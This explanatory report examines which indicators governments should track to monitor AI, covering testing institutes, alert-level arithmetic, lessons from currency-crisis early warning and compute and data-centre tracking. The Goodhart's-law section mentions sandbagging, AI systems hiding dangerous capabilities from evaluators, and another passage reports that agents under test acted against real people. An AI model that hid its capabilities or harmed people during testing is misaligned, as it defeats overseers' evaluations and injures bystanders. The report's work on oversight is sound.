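# Which Indicators a Government Should Track to Monitor AI Development

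## What government monitoring of AI is for

Government monitoring of artificial intelligence is the repeated measurement, by a public body or on its behalf, of what AI systems can do, what goes into building them and what happens when people use them. Central banks similarly track inflation and health ministries track infections, and both act when the figures change. Such quantities are called indicators, and they are measured repeatedly because changes in them help answer a question the government faces. Possible indicators for AI range from the computing power used to train a model to the number of accidents in a year. Collecting all of them is expensive, and many would not help an official who needs to know, in time to act, that AI systems are about to gain a dangerous capability.

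### Measurement and monitoring

The idea that governments should systematically monitor AI goes back to 2021. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic objected that governments gathered information about AI ad hoc, for instance by convening experts, and that this was too slow.

Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement from monitoring. They define measurement as gathering information that reduces one's expected uncertainty about something, and monitoring as carrying out a measurement over time so that changes can be seen. Their main example is facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project tested commercial systems from five companies and found that they performed inconsistently across genders and skin types. A year later the US standards agency NIST examined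 more than a hundred such systems and also found large demographic disparities. Both were audits at a single point in time. Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of results, partly because companies keep updating their systems, so findings about one version may not hold for the next.

A government that tracks several quantities can also compare their trends. If AI for attacking computer systems were improving much faster than AI for defending them, the government would have a reason to fund defence, but it would need to track both to know this.

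### Models, tests and timing

Government monitoring of AI depends heavily on which models the government can see. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Before release it is an internal model, which the developer has trained and may be using but outsiders cannot use. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's AI testing body, wrote to the Prime Minister about the growing risks. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, AISI warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models in-house for months before releasing them, and may never release some, so governments may learn what AI can do only after a considerable delay. Open-weight models are at the opposite extreme. Anyone with the hardware can download the trained parameters and run or alter the model, and the developer cannot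 take it back.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, scored so that models can be compared. DualChem, for example, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI built it with the US government's AI testing centre and ran about 30 frontier models on it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models were generally right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. Scale does not circulate the questions, because models learn widely distributed tests and their scores then mean little.

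A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, mostly in domains where the ability could cause severe harm. It can include a benchmark or a practical task, such as breaking into a simulated company network.

Indicators also differ in timing. A leading indicator changes before the event of concern, and a lagging indicator changes after it. The interval between a signal and the event is the lead time. The start of a very large training run is a leading indicator because it comes before the model exists. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. That count is a lagging indicator, because the attackers already had what they needed by the time the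 attacks were counted.

### The 2021 proposal

Whittlestone and Clark divide what governments might measure into two categories. The first is the capabilities and impacts of AI systems already in use. Governments would test products on the market for bias, robustness and possible misuse. Where no good test existed, they would pay for one, for instance by collecting speech in different regional accents to measure how well speech recognition works on each.

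The other category is upcoming capabilities. Under the proposal, a government would track these largely through published research. It would count papers by subfield and country, follow scores on public benchmarks such as ImageNet for image recognition, and read individual papers for breakthroughs. It would also follow inputs such as computing power, data and funding, which the proposal suggests might sometimes give an earlier warning than test scores. For language models, the proposal describes a direct relationship between the computing power used in development and the potential for benefit or harm, so a government that knew where large amounts of computing power were going could see early who was likely to build highly capable systems.

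They wanted to begin small, with pilot projects that each answered an existing policy need. Most of the eight they list serve economic or social policy:

- checking whom AI datasets do and do not represent
- analysing publications to see where a country leads or lags
- holding competitions to measure progress in areas like industrial robotics
- paying for better tests in commercially important fields
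- tracking which economically relevant tasks AI systems take on
- following adoption sector by sector

The remaining two pilots relate more closely to dangerous capabilities. One is a national record of concrete harms, and the other tracks which actors control the talent, computing power and data that progress depends on. The reason for starting with pilots was the fear that a government would set up a measurement body that never quite connected with the people making decisions.

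Nearly all of this could come from public sources. The paper states in a footnote that governments "would not seek to get privileged access to corporate information" beyond what an ordinary customer could expect. It makes one exception, for security, where monitoring might draw on classified data or on confidential information that companies share about emerging threats.

Relying on public information to monitor AI was reasonable in 2021. The technologies causing problems at the time, such as facial recognition and deepfakes, had been in research and development for well over a decade. Much of that work was public, so an official who read the literature could have anticipated them. The approach works as long as information about the most capable systems becomes public before those systems have significant effects.

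### The gaps that the Ada Lovelace Institute found

By 2023, AI developers were disclosing less about their models. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, uses Whittlestone and Clark's definitions of measurement and monitoring and asks what the UK government in particular was missing. It gives the example of GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the hardware, the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it) and how the company had assembled the training data. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons.

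The institute also reviewed the trackers run by private groups, academics and the European Commission, and found each useful but limited. Stanford's AI Index comes out only once a year. The research group Epoch had catalogued more than 500 models, but it relied on what developers chose to publish, so it missed unreleased ones. The AI Incident Database relied on news stories and user reports, which favour spectacular failures over small, pervasive ones. Some of the projects had no guarantee of continuing. Benchmark scores can also be inflated when test questions end up in a model's training data.

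A government, unlike a think tank, has the power to require answers. The institute suggested mandatory standard reporting of compute and training data, with cloud providers making documentation a condition of use. For sensitive systems, it would begin with an exchange in which companies give advance warning of capabilities and receive regulatory guidance. If that failed, a law could require disclosure for systems above some risk threshold. In a real departure from 2021, the institute also recommended that the government ask frontier developers to report when they begin large training runs, which customers cannot see in progress.

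### Who measures frontier AI for governments now

In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as part of the science and technology department, monitors AI development. Developers give it models before release, and it publishes evaluation results and a Frontier AI Trends Report. It recently found that leading open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to its site. This work depends on developers' goodwill because AISI has no legal power to make companies share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also lists the lack of statutory access to models among ten critical gaps, along with the absence of mandatory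 incident reporting. Problems within AISI can also interrupt its measurements. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents under test acted against real people, and could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). When it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, and that developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The public has seen much less of this work since June, when the administration stopped the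 centre from publishing its model assessments, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports. By November it had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year (about an eighth of AISI's), and it had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It still publishes work on methods, such as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which asks for public comment on a draft about measuring uplift, the help a model gives a user beyond what that person could already do.

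The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the other two lack. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, developers of general-purpose models in the Act's highest risk class must notify the Commission, evaluate the models and report serious incidents. The Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations. The Act's confidentiality rules prevent the Office from publishing much of what it receives.

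### The decisions that indicators serve

An indicator is worth tracking if it would change a decision. For dangerous capabilities, there are roughly four such decisions, which differ in how much advance notice they need and how serious a mistake would be.

Of the decisions that monitoring informs, choosing which models to test more closely does the least harm when it goes wrong, because a mistake only wastes some staff time. Thorough evaluation is slow. AISI's hardest cyber test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). No agency can put that much effort into every model, so agencies need quicker indicators to choose which ones to test thoroughly.

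Another purpose of monitoring is to warn other parts of government. When two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) renewed its warnings to organisations. Its advice included dealing with vulnerabilities within hours and taking offline any systems they cannot patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, also gave caveats. The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, and the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. An agency that omits such caveats will find it harder to convince people of its next warning.

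Preparing defences needs more lead time. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, another £500 million for AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services, and a bill that would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham ordered the review after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he believed AI tools had enabled, so that department had no warning before it was harmed.

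The last decision is whether to restrain the development or release of a model, where a false alarm does the most harm. In 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The American testing centre apparently examined the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but according to Transformer the centre's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. This is close to what Whittlestone and Clark feared in 2021, that a competent measurement body would have only a weak connection to the decision. In Britain, by contrast, AISI has influence with the Prime Minister, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the country lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment, so even an unambiguous signal might lead only to a request.

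### A good indicator for the wrong question

The choice of indicator depends heavily on the decision it will inform. Publication counts, for example, are useful for industrial policy because a science ministry can use them to see which subfields its researchers lead in and which they have neglected. Whittlestone and Clark suggest comparing the counts with benchmark results, since a field with many papers and little progress may need more targeted funding, while one with few papers and fast progress may be a good place to invest. These patterns change over years, so figures that are a few months old are still useful.

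Counts of AI papers by country can miss changes in what AI models can do. GPT-5.6 Sol failed AISI's Zero Energy test in every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in just over five hours without human help. The results surprised AISI. All three models come from one company, and the paper counts would have looked much the same whether or not the newer models had this ability.

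Narrower counts might do somewhat better. Whittlestone and Clark imagined a government responding to a spike in publications on AI for cyberattack by spending more on defence. This would work only if researchers published an advance before someone built it into a frontier model, but a company that will not disclose the size of its model has little reason to publish its hacking advances first. Conversely, the Zero Energy result does not help a science minister decide which university groups to fund.

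## How to test whether an indicator gives warning

An indicator can suit the decision at hand and still give no useful warning, because it moves too late or because it signals so often that officials stop listening. Six questions cover most of the ways a single indicator can fail:

1. How early does it move, relative to the event of concern?
2. How often does it catch the event, and how often does it signal when nothing is coming?
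3. How directly does it bear on a way in which harm could occur?
4. Which developers and models does it cover?
5. How easily can the people or companies it measures game it?
6. What does it cost, and how late do its readings arrive?

A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. If a test identifies every dangerous model but its results arrive six months after release, it is useful mainly for studying past events.

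The question about harm is easiest to answer by writing down the steps between the indicator and the harm. A rise in chip purchases leads to a cyberattack only if the buyers train models with the chips, the training produces hacking ability, and someone with bad intentions gets access. When a model breaks into a realistic simulated network, most of those steps have already happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by researchers, rates trends in computing power as a highly robust signal of where AI is heading, but adds that computing power is necessary for capability and not sufficient. Indicators this far from the harm often move earlier, so a government usually has to give up some directness to get more lead time.

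An indicator can only catch dangerous events at the developers it covers. Suppose it catches 90% of the events at those developers, and they account for 70% of all such events. It then catches 63% overall, and even a perfect indicator with the same coverage would catch only 70%. The most obvious gap in coverage is internal models, which developers have not released. Sarma and colleagues point out that a model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern once it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it.

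### Lead time and the alert level

An indicator's danger level is the value at which a government judges the capability of concern to be present. A government that waited for a reading at that level would respond too late, because every reading is somewhat out of date and a response takes time to organise. It therefore needs to set a lower alert level in advance, at which it must warn or act.

How much lower depends on how fast the quantity grows. Suppose it doubles every T months, a reading takes L months to reach the government, and a response takes R months to take effect. By the time officials see a reading, the quantity has already grown by a factor of 2^(L/T). It grows by a further factor of 2^(R/T) while they respond. For the response to be in place before the quantity reaches the danger level, it has to start at a reading no higher than:

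alert level = danger level × 2^(−(L + R)/T)

With L = 2 and R = 10, the quantity grows for a full year between the measurement and the completed response. If it doubles every seven months, the alert level must stand at about 30% of the danger level, a little under a third. If it doubles every four months, the year contains three doublings and the alert level falls to an eighth. A government might, for instance, consider AI dangerous once it could complete tasks that take a skilled person 80 hours. It would have to act at 24 hours in the first case and at 10 hours in the second. (A later section covers the doubling times that researchers have measured for tasks of this kind.)

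The table shows the alert level as a share of the danger level when reporting takes two months.

| Doubling time | 10-month response | 5-month response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 50% | 67% |
| 7 months | 30% | 50% |
| 4 months | 13% | 30% |
| 2 months | 2% | 9% |

L has to include the gap between measurements. An indicator published once a year can add nearly twelve months to L. If the doubling time is four months, that lowers the alert level by almost another factor of eight. R has to include the time ministers take to decide.

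The same arithmetic applied to Covid-19 in 2020. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, estimated that cases in European countries doubled about every three days until governments intervened, and that the effect of a measure typically appeared nine days after it began, which is time for about three doublings. In Britain, daily confirmed cases rose roughly eightfold in the nine days after the government first recommended that people with symptoms isolate. They also noted that doubling a region's hospital capacity, an immense effort, would give it only three more days. Similarly, a defence that doubles the level of AI capability a country can withstand gives the country only as much extra time as AI capability takes to double.

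Faster growth makes the same indicator less useful. Models at an eighth of the danger level are much weaker than the ones that worry the government, so officials have to extrapolate from them to models with quite different abilities. Progress is also more likely to stall between the two levels, which means more false alarms. Mistakes about the growth rate can also leave too little time to respond. A government that assumes a seven-month doubling time would set its alert level at 30% of the danger level. If the quantity actually doubles every four months, it goes from the alert level to the danger level in just under seven months. The reading takes two months to reach officials, which leaves about five months for a response that needs ten.

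If the required alert level is below today's reading, it is already too late for a comfortable warning, and the government can only shorten the delays. At a four-month doubling time, cutting the response from ten months to five raises the alert level back to 30%, about where it was with seven-month doubling and the slower response. Preparing a response in advance may therefore help more than refining the indicator.

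The formula assumes smooth growth, but models arrive one at a time and some are large jumps, as AISI's Zero Energy results showed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviews twelve companies' safety policies and argues that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. The formula therefore gives the highest defensible alert level, and a careful government would set a lower one.

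### What a signal means when the event is rare

Most of an early indicator's signals may still be wrong. Suppose a dangerous event has a 5% chance of occurring in any given quarter, and an indicator signals before 80% of such events. Its false alarm rate, the share of quarters without an event in which it signals, is 10%. About 70% of its signals would then be false.

In 1,000 quarters there would be 50 events, and the indicator would catch 40 of them. It would also signal in 95 of the 950 quiet quarters. Of the 135 signals, 40 would be real, so a signal means about a 30% chance that the event is coming. False alarms outnumber true ones because there are many more quiet quarters in which they can occur. For rarer events, the chance is even lower. If the event had a 1% chance of happening each quarter, a signal from the same indicator would mean about a 7% chance that it was coming.

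A 30% chance is still six times the usual one. The absence of a signal is also informative, because only 10 events would occur in the 865 quarters without one, a chance of just over 1%.

Whether 30% is enough depends on the action the government is considering. An action that would fully prevent the harm is worth taking if the harm would cost more than about 3.4 times as much as the action. Extra testing of the newest models easily meets that threshold, as do a confidential warning to the people who defend critical networks and bringing forward security work they would have to do anyway. A short hold on a release while testers check the model is also defensible, because the government can lift it within weeks.

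A long restriction is harder to justify. By the same arithmetic, it could still be worthwhile if the possible harm were catastrophic, but the government would be wrong seven times out of ten, and the indicator would signal about once every two years. Ministers who imposed a costly restriction each time would probably lose the authority to do so before a real event occurred. The government would do better to treat the signal as a reason to seek further evidence, from a thorough evaluation or from indicators that do not share the same errors.

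### Setting a threshold from past crises

The 80% and 10% in that example were assumptions. Economists who study currency crises have tried to estimate such figures from history and choose the threshold at the same time. In a currency crisis, investors abandon a country's currency, which forces its value down or drains the central bank's foreign reserves. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed the signals method, which is to monitor several economic quantities and treat a value beyond a set threshold as a signal that a crisis may follow within 24 months.

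In *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, Edison (2000), working at the US Federal Reserve, rebuilt the system. Edison first defined a crisis numerically, combining falls in the exchange rate and losses of reserves into one index and counting a crisis whenever the index rose more than 2.5 standard deviations above its average. This gave 70 crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995.

The next step was to try out a threshold for each indicator, such as the most extreme 10% of values in a country's own history. The percentage is the same for every country, but the value behind it differs. For losses of foreign reserves, the 10% threshold corresponded to a fall of about 22% in Korea, 50% in Mexico and 9% in Thailand. Every month then falls into one of four groups:

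| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A: correct warning | B: false alarm |
| No signal | C: missed warning | D: correct silence |

From these counts comes the noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B / (B + D)] ÷ [A / (A + C)]

The noise-to-signal ratio divides the false alarm rate by the share of pre-crisis months in which the indicator signalled. A ratio of 1 means the indicator signals just as often in quiet times as before a crisis, so it is useless. The method repeats the calculation for a range of thresholds and keeps the threshold with the lowest ratio.

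The ratio also simplifies the false-alarm calculation, because dividing the odds of the event by the ratio gives the odds after a signal. In the invented example, the ratio is 10% divided by 80%, or 0.125. A signal therefore raises a 5% chance, which is odds of 1 to 19, to odds of 8 to 19, or 30%. Real indicators did worse, with ratios from 0.26 to 2.7 when Edison extended the sample to 28 countries and 91 crises. The best of these would raise a 5% chance only to about 17%.

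Choosing the threshold by this ratio favours indicators that rarely give false alarms, even if they miss many crises. The indicator with the best ratio was the deviation of the real exchange rate from its trend. It signalled month after month before some crises but not at all before many others, and it ranked only 15th by the share of crises it caught. Growth in exports had a higher ratio but signalled before 72% of the crises for which there were data. If missing an event would be far worse than a false alarm, a government should accept a higher ratio to miss fewer events.

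The ratio also does not account for timing. Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), in *Some Policy Issues Regarding an Early Warning System*, acknowledge that their earlier rankings treated a signal one month before a crisis the same as one twelve months before, so they tabulated the average lead time separately. If a response takes ten months, only the earlier signal comes early enough. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, argues for judging indicators by the decision the policymaker faces, including whether signals come at the right time and stay stable.

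The method's record is mixed. According to Edison, the Asian economies showed signs of vulnerability months before their crisis began in July 1997, but the system often missed crises or predicted ones that never came. Edison concluded that it could identify countries for closer scrutiny but could not replace that scrutiny. *On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises* attributes many failures of such models to researchers choosing indicators after the fact to explain a particular crisis. An AI indicator is suspect for the same reason if it was chosen because it would have "predicted" last year's incident.

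### Calibrating with too few events

A government watching for an AI-enabled biological attack does not have 70 past cases in 20 countries to test its indicators against. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar problem with forecasts of artificial general intelligence, because the relevant events are too rare to give regular feedback on who was right. Stelling and colleagues add that some harms from AI could be irreversible, so there may be little chance to learn from the first one.

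I think this objection is largely correct about the statistics.

If an indicator had caught four out of five past events, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate would run from about 28% to 99%. With the 5% base rate and 10% false alarm rate from before, the chance that an event follows a signal could be anywhere from 13% to 34%. The false alarm rate is easier to estimate, because most quarters have no event.

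One option is to calibrate indicators on precursor events, which are milder and more common than the event of concern. Edison did something similar for currency crises by counting unsuccessful attacks on a currency as well as successful ones, and by lowering the cut-off for a crisis from the 3 standard deviations used in earlier work to 2.5, which produced more crises to learn from. For AI, an agency could check whether an indicator moved before a model first passed a difficult cyber test, or before a near miss in which an AI system almost caused serious harm. This works best for cyberattacks, where smaller events are already frequent, and less well for biological weapons, since a minor misuse of a chatbot may have little in common with the steps that lead to an attack.

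Expert judgement can fill some of the gaps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 participants using the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. It records both the view that dangerous capabilities are a low-probability, high-impact risk and the view that they are already causing severe harm. People who disagree that much would not agree on a base rate of 5%. Sarma and colleagues also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts'. Experts are probably more useful on narrower questions, such as which step of an attack a model would have to master before it mattered.

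The last option is to accept the uncertainty and leave a wide margin. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments may be unable to tell when they are about to lose the ability to restrain AI, so it recommends a conservative approach. In the alert-level formula, halving the alert level adds one doubling time of warning. It also produces more false alarms, so wide margins make sense mainly for alerts that trigger cheap and reversible actions.

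Sources disagree somewhat about whether to commit to such actions beforehand. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes how attaching a response to a threshold settles who acts and how, without anyone having to predict when. Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic tripwires, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and AI has already passed several impressive milestones without much change in policy. A government can accommodate both points by making further testing and a formal review automatic once the alert level is crossed, while leaving the decision on restrictions to ministers.

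### Goodhart's law and the pull of easy data

Even a well-calibrated indicator can become less reliable once people know that it matters. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well when it becomes a target. An indicator is useful because it moves together with something important. Once people are rewarded for moving the indicator, they find ways to do so without changing the important thing, and the connection between the two weakens.

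Sarma and colleagues give an example from LM Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models. Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversational style, which differed substantially from the version it released. The leaderboard position was therefore poor evidence about the model people could use.

Companies have a reason to score high on commercial benchmarks but low on dangerous-capability tests that lead to restrictions, for instance by making little effort to draw out what the model can do. Stelling and colleagues warn that AI systems might also conceal dangerous capabilities themselves, which researchers call sandbagging. Whoever runs the indicator should therefore ask whether each party would like it to rise or fall. Keeping test questions secret helps against inflated scores, but doesn't stop a developer from submitting a weakened model.

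The cost of collecting data also distorts the choice of indicators, though less deliberately. If a quantity is cheap to collect, analysts soon have a long record of it that they can chart, compare across countries and analyze statistically. They give less attention to indicators with gaps in their records, and over time they can come to define the problem by the data they have.

This happened to some extent in the research on currency crises. The original indicators had to make theoretical sense and be available every month for all the countries. Edison left out corruption and weaknesses in banking and corporate governance because the data were hard to obtain. Edison did include the ratio of a country's short-term debt to its foreign reserves, even though there were no figures before 1986 and only 9 of the 28 countries had any. The yearly change in that ratio signalled before 11 of the 12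 crises for which data existed, the highest share of any indicator. Twelve crises is a small sample, but requiring complete data would have excluded this indicator.

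## Training compute, chips and data centres

Researchers propose training compute more often than any other indicator for monitoring AI. Its popularity may partly reflect convenience, since it is among the easiest indicators to collect, but there are other reasons to track it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that frontier training is detectable, quantifiable and concentrated. It requires large buildings full of expensive chips, outsiders can count those chips, and so few companies can afford them that governments could focus on five to ten. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three firms, whereas export-controlled nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

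A developer also needs the compute before the model exists, so Belfield treats compute as an early proxy for capability that governments can use. OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-2. The argument depends on more compute continuing to produce more capable models, and Belfield accepts that it would weaken if better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with much less compute.

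### Calculating the compute of a training run

The compute of a training run is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, performs about 10^15 operations per second. That speed follows from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, who give 2.0 × 10^20 operations per second for the 200,000 chips of Colossus, a cluster built by Elon Musk's company xAI. A developer that ran 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 90 days would therefore perform:

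100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

The run would pass 10^25 FLOP after three days and 10^26 after about a month. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts (MW), so a cluster half its size would need roughly 150 MW.

Outsiders can estimate the number of chips fairly well but rarely know their utilisation. The research group Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 of the models in its database when it analysed what drives the growth in compute. If the cluster ran at 30% instead of 40%, the total would fall to 2.3 × 10^26. The total depends just as much on the length of the run. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and it expects this growth to end around 2027 because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense.

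The count also depends on numerical precision, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the example run would come to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP at the same utilisation and with no extra chips, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can cross a reporting threshold sooner.

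The simplest way to find out a model's training compute is to get the figure from its developer. There are no public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs would reach about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, but nobody outside the companies can check this extrapolation.

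Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. This is reasonable for a catalogue, but an estimate derived from test results cannot give a government earlier warning than the tests themselves.

### What outsiders can observe

If developers declared large training runs at the start, the government would know the planned compute and finishing date a few months before the model exists. Belfield proposes making such declarations compulsory, and suggests that data centre operators could later supply anonymised usage reports to auditors as a check. Without declarations, a government has to rely on information about the physical supply of compute.

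Chip sales are the broadest of these indicators. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a January 2026 estimate that the world's AI computing capacity equals that of 15 million H100 chips. The estimate relies on financial reports and analysts' figures because companies often do not publish exact sales. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Sales give a little advance notice of new capacity, since Epoch AI assumes that chips are installed a quarter after they are sold. But they mostly show how much compute exists, not which models it will train. Country totals are also uncertain because of possible smuggling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China.

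Individual data centres are easier to track as they are built. Epoch AI first looks for them in company announcements, local news and older databases, then searches satellite images for the site. Cooling equipment outside the buildings, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Repeated images show when builders clear the land, put on roofs and install the cooling. Generators in the United States normally need an air-quality permit, and the application may list how many buildings are planned.

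The cooling equipment matters most for the estimate, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, measures their fans and calculates:

power for computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI then divides the result by the power each chip and its supporting equipment need to get the number of chips. If it does not know the type of chip, it infers the type from what the owner was buying at the time.

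Epoch AI has tested the method against known cases. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in the permit. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. It estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors can be larger when analysts misidentify equipment. Epoch AI first estimated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken one type of cooler for another.

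A monitoring agency could do this work itself. Low-resolution images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are free and frequent enough to date the start of construction, and the agency would need to buy sharper ones only to count fans. Training the analysts is the difficult part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to interpret the images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own satellite-based model to companies instead of publishing it. The two also disagree about Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Epoch AI found was the first to reach a gigawatt and SemiAnalysis ranked fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*.

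### The largest sites and their growth

In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 96 AI data centres with a combined 15.1 GW of power for computing equipment. The table shows the four largest by power and the users Epoch AI had identified in June.

| Site | Power for computing | Computing capacity, in H100 equivalents | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | Anthropic |
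| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | OpenAI |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | OpenAI, Microsoft |

New Carlisle uses the most power of the four sites but ranks third in computing capacity, because it gets about a third less computing out of each megawatt than the others. A government that tracked only power would rank the sites wrongly and underestimate growth in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since 2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven.

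Pilz and colleagues found somewhat slower growth over a longer period. They compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025 and fitted trends to the systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 2.7), doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Power needs doubled each year and hardware costs grew 1.9-fold. This doubling time is compatible with the earlier one, which tracks only the record holder over less than two years rather than the top ten over six.

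Both datasets have large gaps. Pilz and colleagues estimate that theirs contains only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, though it includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. Epoch AI estimates the coverage of its newer database at 45%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30 to 78%. The missing sites are probably smaller on average, because very large ones are hard to overlook. The gaps therefore matter little for identifying who can train a frontier model, but more for estimating a country's total computing capacity. Pilz and colleagues attribute about 75% of the capacity in their data to the United States and 15% to China. The largest Chinese site may be much smaller than the largest American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

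Figures for individual sites can also change after publication. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Meta's Prometheus site had about 760,000 H100 equivalents, the most of any site at the time, and projected that it would have a million by October. Prometheus is not among the five largest sites in the November list, although the fifth has only 637,000. Epoch AI has apparently revised its estimate downwards. An agency that reports such figures to ministers should give ranges and keep old editions, so that nobody mistakes a revision for a real change.

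### Where to set a reporting threshold

Two compute thresholds now matter most in law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its highest risk class if the developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Both numbers reflect choices about how many models an authority wants to see, not points at which models become dangerous. A lower threshold covers more models that pose no unusual risk, and the authority is less likely to know about every model above the threshold. Epoch AI warns that for thresholds well below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP, the number of published models could easily be four times its projections.

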